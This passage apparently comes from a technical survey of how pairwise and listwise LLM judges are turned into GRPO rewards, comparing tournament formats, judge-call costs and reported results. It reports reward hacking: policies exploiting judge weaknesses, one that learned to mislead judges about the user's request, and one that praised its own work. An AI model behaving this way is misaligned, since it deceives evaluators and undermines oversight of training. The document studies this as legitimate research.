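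The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B with pairwise judges, using win rates within the group as rewards, and saw the same pattern. The policy trained with a non-reasoning judge exploited that judge's weaknesses, and the one trained with a reasoning judge learned to deceive stronger judges too. The second policy scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, where the policy from the pointwise run scored only 39.1 percent. The two runs used reasoning judges of different sizes, so the gap can't be attributed to the judging format.

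Part of the pairwise policy's strategy was to mislead GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for, so that the competing answer seemed to fall short. Raina and colleagues' explanation depends on the other answer giving the judge a stable point of reference, but a policy trained on comparisons can learn to undermine that reference.

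## Turning comparisons within a group into rewards

A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, but GRPO needs a number for every answer in the group. Methods for producing that number differ in which pairs they send to the judge and how they combine the verdicts. To illustrate the differences, this section uses an invented group of eight answers to one prompt, labeled A to H from best to worst in true quality. Of the 28 possible pairs, the judge would get only one wrong, preferring F to B.

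### Comparing every pair

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of answers, and each answer's reward is its win rate. A wins all seven of its comparisons, B and C win five each, D wins four, E and F win three each, G wins one, and H wins none. The judge's mistake changes only the win rates of B and F, leaving B tied with C and F tied with E.

The average win rate in a group is always one half, because every win for one answer is a loss for another. Trainers normally watch the average reward to see whether training is working, but here it stays flat even if the policy improves a great deal. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with such a reward, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation favors, on average, answers that tend to beat the policy's other answers. If the judge's preferences follow a single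 scale of strength, this moves the policy up the scale. In general, though, the update isn't the gradient of any objective, so training may not steadily increase any quantity. With a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy could drift toward A, then C, then B, and never settle.

Win rates can also be computed from pointwise scores, without a pairwise judge. For *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues also had a model score images one at a time, then trained on win rates from comparing the scores within each group. With the same scoring model, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style much less than when training used the scores directly. Some of the stability that *Pref-GRPO* gained from win rates therefore came from ignoring how far apart the scores were, which takes no extra judge calls.

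Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, used a round robin in which the policy judges its own answers. They call it "Copeland-style", after a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat head to head. The policy writes four answers per prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. Copeland's rule would count a 3–1 split as one full win, but *SERL* counts each verdict separately. If the four verdicts on B and F in the example split 3–1 for F, B would get credit for one verdict, and its win rate would be 21/28, or 0.75, instead of 5/7, or 0.71. A wrong majority verdict therefore affects the win rates less when the four verdicts are split than when they are unanimous.

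*SERL* also trains the policy as a judge. Each verdict earns +1 if its winner has the higher reward of the two answers, −1 if it has the lower one, and 0 if they are equal. This rewards consistency, which doesn't make the judge accurate. To counter a preference for longer answers, Ou and colleagues ignore comparisons in which one answer is more than about 20 percent longer than the other, and give a winner more credit when it is the shorter answer. The formula still divides by the total number of comparisons, so an answer much longer or shorter than the rest has few chances to earn credit and ranks near the bottom even if it is good.

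The policy, Qwen3-8B, improved its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4 to 59.9 percent. It reached only 54.5 percent without the reward for judging and 54.0 percent without swapping the order of the answers. Without swapping, the judge came to favor whichever answer came second. The average summary was about 600 tokens with the length control, but grew past 1,000 within a few steps without it. These ablations suggest that a policy can learn from its own comparisons, but that the safeguards account for much of the gain.

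### Comparing with one anchor

A group of eight answers needs only seven comparisons if one answer, the anchor, is compared with each of the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this format and four others for *ArenaRL*. Their policy produces the anchor by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at each step, and samples the other seven answers with more randomness. The judge reads two answers, including the reasoning and tool calls that led to them, and scores both. It judges each pair in both orders, and each answer's two scores are added together. The anchor's score is its average over the seven comparisons.

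Suppose D is the anchor and the totals are 17 for B, 16 for A, 15 for C, 13 for D, 12 for E, 11 for F, 9 for G and 8 for H. The order is nearly right, but B comes out ahead of A because the judge never compared the two directly. A single anchor shows how far each answer is above or below it, but gives less information about how two answers on the same side of it compare with each other.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, draw the anchor at random from the group. An answer that beats it gets +1 and every other answer gets −1, and these numbers serve directly as advantages. If the draw falls on D, then A, B and C get +1 and the rest get −1. (D can't beat itself, so the rule as written gives it −1 too.)

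The policy learns nothing from this group about the order of A, B and C, but the next prompt gets a new random anchor. Over all seven possible opponents, an answer with a win rate of w has an average advantage of 2w − 1, so a random anchor gives a noisy estimate of the round-robin win rate with few comparisons. B, which wins five of its seven comparisons, has an average advantage of 0.43, but any single draw gives it either +1 or −1.

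Some draws of the anchor are useless because they give all or nearly all the answers the same reward. If A is the anchor, all eight answers get −1, and if H is the anchor, all but H get +1. *Writing-Zero* removes both cases by discarding a prompt when the absolute value of the average advantage exceeds 0.6. Jia and colleagues had considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the anchor, but the policy would soon produce better answers than that one.

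They trained Qwen3-32B-Base, which had received no instruction tuning, to write in Chinese. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary GRPO and a conventional reward model. The two benchmarks disagree about which was better:

| Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Conventional reward model with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge with a random anchor | 8.29 | 3.84 |

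Jia and colleagues trust the in-house test more than WritingBench because WritingBench did not penalize the gibberish that the model trained with conventional rewards had begun to produce. That model had also learned to praise its own work, and explanations of how well the text met the request made up about 22 percent of its average answer, compared with about 4 percent for the model trained on comparisons.

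The pairwise judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model. On two sets of human preferences about writing, it picked the preferred text 57.5 and 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 percent for the reward model. Here too, test accuracy did not predict how well a reward held up in training. But the runs also differed in the judge's training data, in whether it reasoned before deciding, and in the algorithm, so the pairwise judge's better result in training can't be credited to the random anchor or to pairwise comparison in general.

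Human evaluation of a second pair of models, which started from a fine-tuned policy, was less decisive. People rated the two models equal on 120 of 166 prompts. They preferred the model trained on comparisons on 28 and the one trained on conventional rewards on 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Elimination brackets and Swiss rounds

*ArenaRL*'s preferred format, seeded single elimination, starts with the anchor comparisons and uses the resulting order to seed a knockout. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. In the example, B beats H, A beats G, C beats F and D beats E in the first round. B beats D and A beats C in the semifinals, and A beats B in the final, which corrects the error in the seeding. Answers that lose in the same round are ranked by their average scores from all their matches so far. If those averages are in the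 right order, the final ranking is also right. The format takes 14 comparisons, compared with 28 for the round robin.

The seeding prevents good answers from eliminating each other early. In a random draw of eight answers, the best two land in the same half of the bracket three times out of seven, in which case the second-best loses before the final. If they meet in the first round, the second-best finishes no higher than fifth, and training pushes the policy away from it.

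Double elimination removes an answer only after its second loss. *ArenaRL* draws the bracket at random to keep comparisons at 14. For example, the draw might be A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H.

1. A, C, E and G win and stay in the main bracket. The other four drop into the losers' bracket.
2. A beats C and E beats G. Among the losers, B beats D and F beats H, so D and H are out.
3. C and G now join the losers' bracket, where C beats F and B beats G.
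4. A beats E in the main bracket. B beats C and then E, and finally loses to A again.

E finishes third, although C and D are both better, because its first two comparisons were against F and G. D finishes seventh because it was compared with C and B. The judge made no mistakes in these 14 comparisons, so the ranking errors come entirely from the draw.

In a Swiss tournament, no answer is eliminated. Each round pairs answers with the same number of wins, and a group of eight plays three rounds, or 12 comparisons. Ties are broken by the opponents' total wins. After the same opening draw and second-round pairs, A and E have two wins each, B, C, F and G have one, and D and H have none. In the third round, A beats E, C beats G, D beats H, and F beats B, which is the judge's only mistake. The final order is A, E, C, F, B, G, D, H.

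*ArenaRL* turns every ranking into rewards in the same way. The best answer has rank 0, the worst has rank N − 1, and

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

In a group of eight, the rewards are 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. GRPO then standardizes them. The table shows the resulting advantages for the last four formats. For the round robin, it shows the advantages computed directly from win rates.

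| Answer | Round robin | One anchor | Seeded elimination | Double elimination | Swiss rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.65 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| B | 0.71 | 1.53 | 1.09 | 1.09 | −0.22 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| E | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| F | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| G | −1.18 | −1.09 | −1.09 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
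| H | −1.65 | −1.53 | −1.53 | −1.53 | −1.53 |

Ranks always produce the same eight advantages, however small the gaps between the answers, so this conversion still amplifies noise, but it prevents the noise from making one advantage much larger than the rest.

Knockout brackets also take longer than their number of comparisons suggests, because each round has to wait for the winners of the previous one. A round robin can send all its queries to the judge at once. *GenSelect* (2025), which is about choosing the best of several solutions to a problem, notes that knockouts reduce computation but add this delay.

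### A test on travel planning

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of the five formats, using groups of eight. They tested each resulting model on 250 travel-planning requests, 50 for each of five tasks. Two commercial models compared its plans with reference plans from a stronger model. The table shows win rates in percent for the nearby-place search task and the average for the other four tasks.

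| Format | All five tasks | Search for nearby places | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Round robin | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |
| Seeded elimination | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Double elimination | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Swiss rounds | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination is nearly as accurate as a round robin for much less work. The overall averages support this, but almost all the differences between formats come from one task with 50 requests. On the other four tasks, the five formats averaged between 23.2 and 24.6 percent, with seeded elimination last. Even the overall averages each have a sampling error of about three points, not counting variation between training runs.

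The experiment also measures the trained policies' performance, not how closely each format's ranking matched the round robin's. It is good evidence that all five formats can train a policy on this task, but weak evidence about which is best. The same seeded format reached 41.8 percent in the paper's main experiment, a difference of nine points, so other training choices probably matter at least as much as the format.

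### Repeating the tournament

A random draw distorts the rewards less if the tournament is repeated with new draws. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for research reports. It shuffles the answers, splits them into pairs, and gives each winner one point, then repeats these steps with the winners until one answer remains. After several tournaments, it adds up each answer's points and scales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

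Suppose that three tournaments give these points:

| Answer | First | Second | Third | Total | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

B's total is low because it lost in the first round of both tournaments, to A in the first and, by the judge's mistake, to F in the second. More tournaments would correct this. Scaling the tournament points matters because the full reward also includes one point for following the required format, which unscaled points could outweigh. Scaling otherwise makes no difference, because GRPO cancels it.

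However often it is repeated, a knockout tournament favours the best answer much more than round-robin win rates do, because it gives the winner three points and half the group none. With a perfect judge and endless repeats, A's advantage would be 2.32, B's 0.61 and C's 0.14, and the other five would be negative. Win rates from the same judge would give the top four advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22. *Tournament-GRPO* therefore trains the policy mainly to imitate the winner. This may speed up learning when the winner is the best answer, but it also gives more weight to an answer that wins by exploiting a weakness of the judge.

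Yang and colleagues varied the number of tournaments, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The table shows overall scores on Deep Research Bench.

| Tournaments per group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one pass over the data | 42.4 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 |
| After two passes | 50.2 | 53.0 | 47.8 | 55.0 | 53.8 |

Scores rise and fall with no clear pattern as the number of tournaments increases, even though more tournaments should make the rewards less noisy. Using three tournaments gave the best score after one training pass and the worst after two. Yang and colleagues suggest that different settings suit different stages of training. Since each score comes from a single run, chance is at least as good an explanation, and differences of a few points between reward designs on this benchmark deserve little weight.

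They also tested a listwise version, in which the judge reads four answers at once and picks two to advance. With eight tournaments, it had the highest score after two passes, 55.1, but with three tournaments it scored only 46.0.

### Using the judge where a verifier can't decide

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Mistral AI and the University of Cambridge, uses comparisons to supplement an automatic verifier. On a mathematics problem, the verifier marks each answer right or wrong. If all eight answers in a group get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Arena* sends only these groups to a judge, which compares the reasoning in the answers. When the marks differ, it uses the verifier's rewards.

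The judge starts comparing answers before the whole group is finished. It compares each new answer with three earlier ones: the current best, median and worst by win rate. The second answer to finish can be compared with only one other and the third with two, so a group of eight needs at most 18 comparisons.

Win rates are fair in a round robin because every answer faces all the others. In a shorter schedule, they also depend on which opponents each answer faced. Suppose B has beaten C and D and lost to A, while F has beaten G and H and lost to D. Both have won two out of three, but B's opponents were much stronger. A Bradley-Terry fit accounts for opponent strength. If the strengths of A, C, D, G and H are 3, 1, 0, −2 and −3, the fit puts B at about 2.2 and F at about −0.8.

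*Reasoning Arena* fits the strengths of all the answers at once and scales them to between 0 and 1. A penalty pulls the strengths toward zero, because an answer that has won every comparison would otherwise have infinite strength. The method also randomizes the order in which the judge reads each pair.

The fit can't make up for missing comparisons. Suppose the answers finish in the order D, H, G, F, E, A, C, B, and the median of an even number of answers is the higher of the middle two. D is the best answer until A finishes, and it beats E, F, G and H before losing to A. B and C each beat E and H and lose to A. With full credit for every win, the fitted strengths are about 1.7 for A, 0.8 for D and 0.4 for B and C. D comes second because it was never compared with B or C, both of which the judge would have preferred. Raw win rates give the same top four in the same order, so the fit changes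 little here.

Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model and used the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. In the versions that used the judge selectively, it judged between 43 and 47 percent of groups. The scores are averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

| Reward | Groups sent to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | None | 46.3 |
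| Pointwise judge | All | 47.3 |
| Round robin | All | 51.6 |
| Verifier plus pointwise judge | Those with identical marks | 51.3 |
| Verifier plus round robin | Those with identical marks | 53.5 |
| Verifier plus best, median and worst | Those with identical marks | 53.9 |

The largest gain over the verifier alone was on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the final version scored 59.0, compared with 46.0. Two other judge models also produced clear improvements. The shorter schedule did about as well as the round robin, scoring higher on four benchmarks and lower on two.

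Training also needed about half as many generated answers per step, 455 instead of 908, because the verifier-only run discarded uniform groups and had to replace them. The time per step fell by 27 percent with the shorter schedule and 41 percent with the round robin, but the judge required extra hardware.

Most of the improvement comes from using the judge selectively. Adding a pointwise judge for groups that the verifier marked entirely right or entirely wrong gained 5.0 points over the verifier alone, and replacing that judge with a round robin gained another 2.2. The second gain may overstate the value of comparing answers, because the pointwise judge could give only 0 (wrong), 0.5 (right with minor errors) or 1 (completely right). In these groups, such a judge will often give the same scores as the verifier and leave the answers tied.

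The judge also sees the correct final answer, which an essay doesn't have, and this can distort its verdicts on groups where every answer is wrong. The paper gives an example about counting the possible scores in a quiz, where the correct answer is 27. One response guesses 41. The other claims to see a pattern in small cases and extrapolates it to get 20. The judge prefers the second because it shows some reasoning and because 20 is closer to 27. But closeness means little in a counting problem, and the pattern evidently breaks down before the tenth question. Training on this verdict rewards an unproven extrapolation for being closer to the correct answer.

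### What large developers report

Several developers of large models describe pairwise judges in their technical reports. They mostly use simpler schedules than the tournaments above.

Moonshot AI trains its model to judge its own answers. According to a published summary of the *Kimi K2* report, the model answers a wide range of general prompts, and a critic version of it ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics.

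For creative writing and summarization, ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025; also called Seed-Thinking-v1.5) uses a judge that compares two answers. The reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes" or "no", so a narrow win earns less than a clear one. ByteDance reports that this made training more stable than conventional reward models did, especially when the same run included problems that could be checked automatically. It suggests that pairwise judging produces fewer extreme scores, which keeps the two kinds of reward on similar scales. It also says that direct comparison keeps the judge from focusing on irrelevant details. Tripathi and colleagues found instead that comparison made judges more easily swayed by assertiveness, wordiness and flattery, though their judges had not been trained for the purpose.

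*Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) gives the most detail. The policy writes 16 answers per prompt. A full round robin would take 120 comparisons, which the report calls prohibitively expensive, so the answers form a ring and the judge compares each one with the next, which takes 16. Every answer appears once in each position. The judge gives both answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and states a preference from 1 (strongly for the first answer) to 6 (strongly for the second). The preference is used only to break ties between the two scores. For example, if both answers get a 4 and the preference is 3, slightly in favor of the first, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. An answer's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores, adjusted for length.

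Counting wins would work badly in such a sparse schedule. If B were between A and F in the ring, it would lose both of its comparisons and tie with the worst answer in the group. Averaging scores avoids this, because B can lose to A and still get a 4. However, the reward then depends on the judge applying the scoring scale in roughly the same way in every comparison. In this respect, NVIDIA's method is close to pointwise scoring in which the judge also sees a second answer.

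The reasoning before the final answers grew quickly during training, but the judge was given only the answers, so it couldn't detect this. The length adjustment addresses the problem. NVIDIA added a bonus for answers with shorter reasoning than the rest of the group, and another for the answer with the shortest reasoning if its quality was near the top. Verbosity fell by 30 percent without a loss of accuracy.

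A later NVIDIA report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), returns to comparing all pairs to ensure high-quality training signals, but keeps the earlier method of combining the scores. The ring was therefore a way to save computation, and NVIDIA dropped it when it prioritized reward quality.

Other developers compare each answer with a reference answer from outside the group. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) returns its confidence that the policy's answer beats a fixed reference. When a reference is available, Shopee's model in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) gets a reward of 1 if its answer is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. Shopee added 6,000 examples of ties to the judge's training data so that the judge could recognize answers of similar quality.

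## How many judge calls each method needs

Comparing each answer with an outside reference takes one judge call per answer, the same as pointwise scoring. When the judge compares answers within a group instead, the number of calls depends on how many pairs it compares.

A round robin compares every pair of the N answers once, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Comparing one anchor with each of the other answers takes N − 1. A knockout bracket also takes N − 1, regardless of the draw, because each comparison eliminates one answer until only one is left. Seeded elimination runs the anchor comparisons and then the bracket, for a total of 2(N − 1). A Swiss tournament has log₂ N rounds of N/2 comparisons each, for a total of (N/2) log₂ N. *Reasoning Arena* uses three live anchors and takes 3N − 6 comparisons, because the first three answers to finish need three comparisons in total and each later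 answer needs three more.

| Method | Calls for N answers | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise judging | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One anchor | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| One bracket, random draw | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| Pointwise scoring | N | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Ring | N | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Swiss rounds | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 192 |
| Seeded elimination | 2(N − 1) | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| Three live anchors | 3N − 6 | 18 | 42 | 186 |
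| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

Using one anchor or one random bracket takes one call fewer in total than scoring every answer. Comparing every pair takes many more calls. With 64 answers, such a round robin takes 31.5 calls per answer, while three live anchors take just under three.

Seeded elimination can rank a larger group than a round robin with about the same number of comparisons. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with a round robin on groups of 8, which takes 28 comparisons, and another with seeded elimination on groups of 16, which takes 30. The second policy's win rate on travel planning was about nine points higher. It also had to write twice as many answers during training, so only the amount of judging was nearly equal.

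Judging each pair in both orders doubles the pairwise count, so *ArenaRL*'s groups of 16 take 60 calls. Scoring each rubric item separately multiplies the pointwise count by the number of items. The rubrics in *Tournament-GRPO* have five to seven items, so scoring a group of eight this way takes 40 to 56 calls, more than a round robin takes when its judge reads the whole rubric at once.

*Reasoning Arena* reduces the number of calls by using the judge only where the verifier can't decide. Zhou and colleagues needed an average of 12.5 calls per group with a round robin and 7.7 with live anchors. The live-anchor average is slightly lower than the 8 calls per group needed to score every answer in every group.

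When the goal is only to find the best answer, the judge can focus on the strongest candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) first compares candidates around a ring, then compares each one only with a few of the strongest, called pivots. With N candidates and k pivots, the number of comparisons grows with Nk rather than N². This method suits GRPO less well because GRPO also trains on the order of the weaker answers.

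### Why calls don't predict training time

Yang and colleagues measured both judge calls and training time for *Tournament-GRPO*, using groups of eight.

| Reward | Listed judge calls per prompt | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 8 | 11.5 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.6 |

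A single tournament made one fewer call than pointwise scoring but took five times as long. The difference in time per call is even larger, because the pointwise row averages five methods, three of which score each rubric item in a separate call. With those calls included, the pointwise methods averaged about 27 to 37 calls per prompt. The round robin made roughly as many but took nearly eight times as long.

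The paper doesn't break down the hours, so any explanation is an inference. Longer inputs could explain part of the fivefold difference in time between a bracket and scoring each answer once, but not all of it. Each comparison contains two answers, so for a group of eight the judge reads 14 answers in a bracket and 56 in a round robin, compared with 8 when it scores each answer once. All the judges returned verdicts without explanations, so most of their work was reading, and a bracket requires less than twice as much reading as scoring each answer once.

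Waiting between rounds may also add time, but it doesn't explain why the round robin, which has no such delay, was the slowest method. The round robin took 15 hours longer than four tournaments, which used the same 28 calls.

Much of the time probably went to something other than judging, since each extra tournament added only three to five hours. If the first tournament's calls took about as long, other work filled some 55 of its 59.7 hours, while the pointwise runs took 11.5 hours in total with the same starting policy, data and group size. Perhaps the policies trained on comparisons wrote longer reports or searched the web more. Zhou and colleagues report such an effect. Their run with a pointwise judge on every group took less than half as long per step as their run with a round robin on every group, but they warn against comparing the two times because the pointwise policy wrote much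 shorter answers.

Calls also add less time when the judge has plenty of hardware. Zhou and colleagues ran enough copies of the judge to avoid queues, so a step took about as long with a round robin on every group (28 calls) as with pointwise scoring on fewer than half of the groups (3.8 calls on average). The extra calls required more hardware instead. With fixed hardware, extra calls take more time, which explains the sixfold slowdown with a pairwise judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

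Delay also matters in asynchronous training, where the policy keeps writing new answers while earlier ones are being judged. By the time a slow verdict arrives, the answer is stale, meaning that an older version of the policy wrote it. In a round robin of eight, the last answer to finish still needs seven comparisons, compared with three when using live anchors.

Some pairs of answers can be too long for a judge to compare. Zhou and colleagues found that two complete reasoning traces can exceed 160,000 tokens, while their judge could take in only 32,768. Their judge therefore reads only the reasoning in the policy's final response, which is shorter.

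### Judging the whole group in one call

A listwise judge avoids most of the repeated reading because it reads each answer once, so the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of answers. Yu and colleagues designed *RewardAnything* partly for this reason, and they note that a group of ten answers takes 45 pairwise comparisons but only one listwise call. That call is still longer than a pointwise call, so a fair estimate of the compute would count tokens as well as calls.

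The input limit is the main difficulty. Yu and colleagues trained their judge on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, including the principle, the prompt and all the answers. That leaves at most about 250 tokens per answer in a group of eight and under 130 in a group of 16, which is enough for short chat replies but not for research reports. The judge may work on longer inputs, but it was not trained on them.

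Order effects are harder to remove when a judge compares eight answers in one call than in pairwise judging, because eight answers can be ordered in 40,320 ways and a pair in only two. *RewardAnything* hides the names of the models that wrote the answers and shuffles the answers, but the result of a single call still reflects one order. Averaging over several shuffles would help but require more calls.

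When a single call scores the whole group, the group may also lose all its rewards if the judge's output is malformed or omits an answer. In a round robin of eight answers, a bad verdict affects only one of 28 comparisons. Yu and colleagues rewarded their judge during training for valid formatting and for scoring every answer, which should make such failures rarer.

On the paper's own benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter judge put 81.9 percent of pairs in the right order, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5 percent. Training it on pairs instead of lists lowered accuracy to 73.2 percent. Listwise judging can evidently work well, but the benchmark's answers came from ten different models and probably differed more from one another than eight samples from one policy would.

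*Tournament-GRPO*'s version with four answers per call is a compromise. A group of eight takes three calls because the tournament stops when two answers remain. In general, a group of N answers takes N/2 − 1 calls when N is a power of two. Running eight tournaments on a group of eight takes 24 calls, which is still fewer than one round robin.

### Spending the same budget on scores

A round robin uses (N − 1)/2 calls per answer. For a group of eight that is 3.5, so the same calls could score every answer three or four times. If the errors are independent, averaging m scores divides the noise by √m, and the averages put two answers in the right order with probability

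$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\,\sqrt{m}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

In the earlier example, where the answers were 0.02 apart and the noise was 0.03, scoring each answer once ranked the better one higher 68 percent of the time. Averaging m = 3.5 scores per answer raises this to 81 percent. In a group of 16, a round robin takes 120 calls, enough to score each answer 7.5 times, which raises it to 90 percent.

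Each comparison may not need to be right 81 percent of the time, because a round robin also pools evidence. Suppose the other six answers in the group lie midway between the two in question. If single verdicts on the pair are right 68 percent of the time, the win rates order the pair correctly about 77 percent of the time, splitting ties evenly. Verdicts that are right about 71 percent of the time are enough to reach 81 percent. But if the other six answers are all clearly better or clearly worse than the pair, comparisons with them don't help order the pair, so the direct verdict must be right 81 percent of the time. An equal budget therefore raises the accuracy each comparison needs from 68 percent to between 71 and 81 percent, and in a group of nearly equal answers it should be toward the lower end.

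Repeated scores often share errors, so averaging them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Repeats add nothing with a judge like Gemini-3-Flash, whose repeated scores were identical. They are also unnecessary if the judge doesn't reason before scoring and the trainer can average the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities, because one call then gives the value that the average of many repeats would approach.

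Experiments have compared the two methods at equal budgets for choosing the best answer, and their results disagree. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chat answers, either by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 or by comparing the two. Comparing took one call per pair instead of two, and it captured 61 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one, while scoring captured 21 percent. Scoring did worse mainly because GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 60 percent of pairs. When the scores tied but the reference labels rated one answer higher, comparing was right 78.5 percent of the time.

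Five hundred of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the overall figures but can hardly explain the result on tied scores. The advantage of pairwise comparison did not carry over to a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where scoring did better than comparing every pair and better than a smaller set of comparisons that used the same number of tokens. Landesberg advises testing the judge on the same kind of choice it will have to make.

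*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a more favorable result for comparing. Models chose among their own solutions to coding and mathematics problems, and both the solutions and the judge calls counted toward the budget. A budget of 64, for example, covers 16 solutions with 48 comparisons, or 32 solutions with one score each. At equal budgets, comparing solutions identified correct ones more often than scoring them individually. The pointwise runs used their extra budget for more solutions, not repeated scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging several scores per solution would have closed the gap. A correct and an incorrect solution also differ more clearly than two competent essays do.

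In Huang and Zhou's test on conference papers, repeated scoring beat pairwise comparison at an equal budget, but their judge was much weaker than GPT-5.

No published training run seems to have compared a round robin with 3.5 scores per answer. The closest comparison is an unintended one in *Tournament-GRPO*, where three methods that score rubric items separately made more judge calls than the round robin. After one pass over the data, policies trained with those methods scored 37.0 to 42.8 on Deep Research Bench, compared with 46.3 for the round robin. After two passes, the best of them scored 50.7 and the round robin 50.6. But the extra calls covered different criteria, and no score was averaged over repeated calls.

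Another way to save calls is to use the comparisons earlier, to train the judge. *IRPM* (2026) starts from pairs of answers with a known preference and has the judge write several evaluations of each answer, each ending in a score. The judge earns a reward when it scores the preferred answer higher than the other. This teaches it a consistent scale, so it can then score answers one at a time. *IRPM* reports accuracy equal to strong pairwise judges, which would need nearly 5,000 comparisons to rank 100 answers. If the result also holds for answers as similar as those in a GRPO group, trainers could collect the comparisons once and then need only N calls per prompt.

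## Keeping an absolute standard alongside comparisons

A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers even when both are terrible. If a policy writes eight bad essays for one prompt and eight good ones for another, a round robin within each group gives the best essay a win rate of 1 in both. The win rates don't show that one group is better than the other, but GRPO also discards much of this information when it trains on pointwise scores.

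### What a relative reward leaves out

| Information in the judge's scores | Pointwise scores in GRPO | Win rates or ranks in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| How good the group is overall | Lost | Lost |
| Whether the policy is improving | Kept in the average score | Lost |
| How widely the group's answers differ | Lost, unless the trainer skips the division by the standard deviation | Lost |
| Which gaps within the group are larger than others | Kept | Lost with ranks, partly kept with win rates |

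GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the group's overall quality has no effect in either format. The policy loses nothing by this, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1 and can't all rise together. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore doesn't favor any answer over another. It changes the noise in the updates but not their average.

Switching to pairwise rewards removes a measure of progress, because the average win rate stays at one half even as the policy improves, whereas an average pointwise score can rise. But the earlier cases of judge exploitation show that a rising score doesn't prove improvement, so it is safer to measure progress outside the reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) samples answers to a fixed set of creative-writing prompts at intervals during training, has judges compare them, and fits Elo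 ratings to the verdicts. It produces one set of ratings with a proxy judge and another with a "Gold" judge that serves as the standard. A policy whose rating rises under the proxy judge but not under the Gold judge is probably exploiting its judge.

Using ranks as rewards also means that skipping the division by the standard deviation no longer helps. Every group of eight answers has the same evenly spaced rewards, so nearly equal answers would still produce a full-sized update.

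The last row of the table matters most when one answer is much worse than the rest. Suppose seven answers are good and nearly equal, and the eighth is gibberish. A pointwise judge might give seven 8s and a 1, which produces advantages of 0.38 for each good answer and −2.65 for the gibberish. With ranks, which Zhang and colleagues use in *ArenaRL*, the gibberish gets only −1.53, and the worst good answer gets −1.09 although it is barely worse than the best. Win rates can restore the large gap if the judge's verdicts between good answers are close to evenly split. Averaged over many repeats, each good answer would then have a win rate of 4/7 and the gibberish 0.

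This loss may not hurt much in practice. In another test, Choi and colleagues used ranks to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to follow instructions with checkable constraints, such as a ban on commas. Its average reward stayed above that of a policy trained with GRPO throughout training, on both the training and validation prompts. This was true even though the average was calculated from the reward model's scores, and rank training ignored the gaps between those scores.

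### Fixed reference answers

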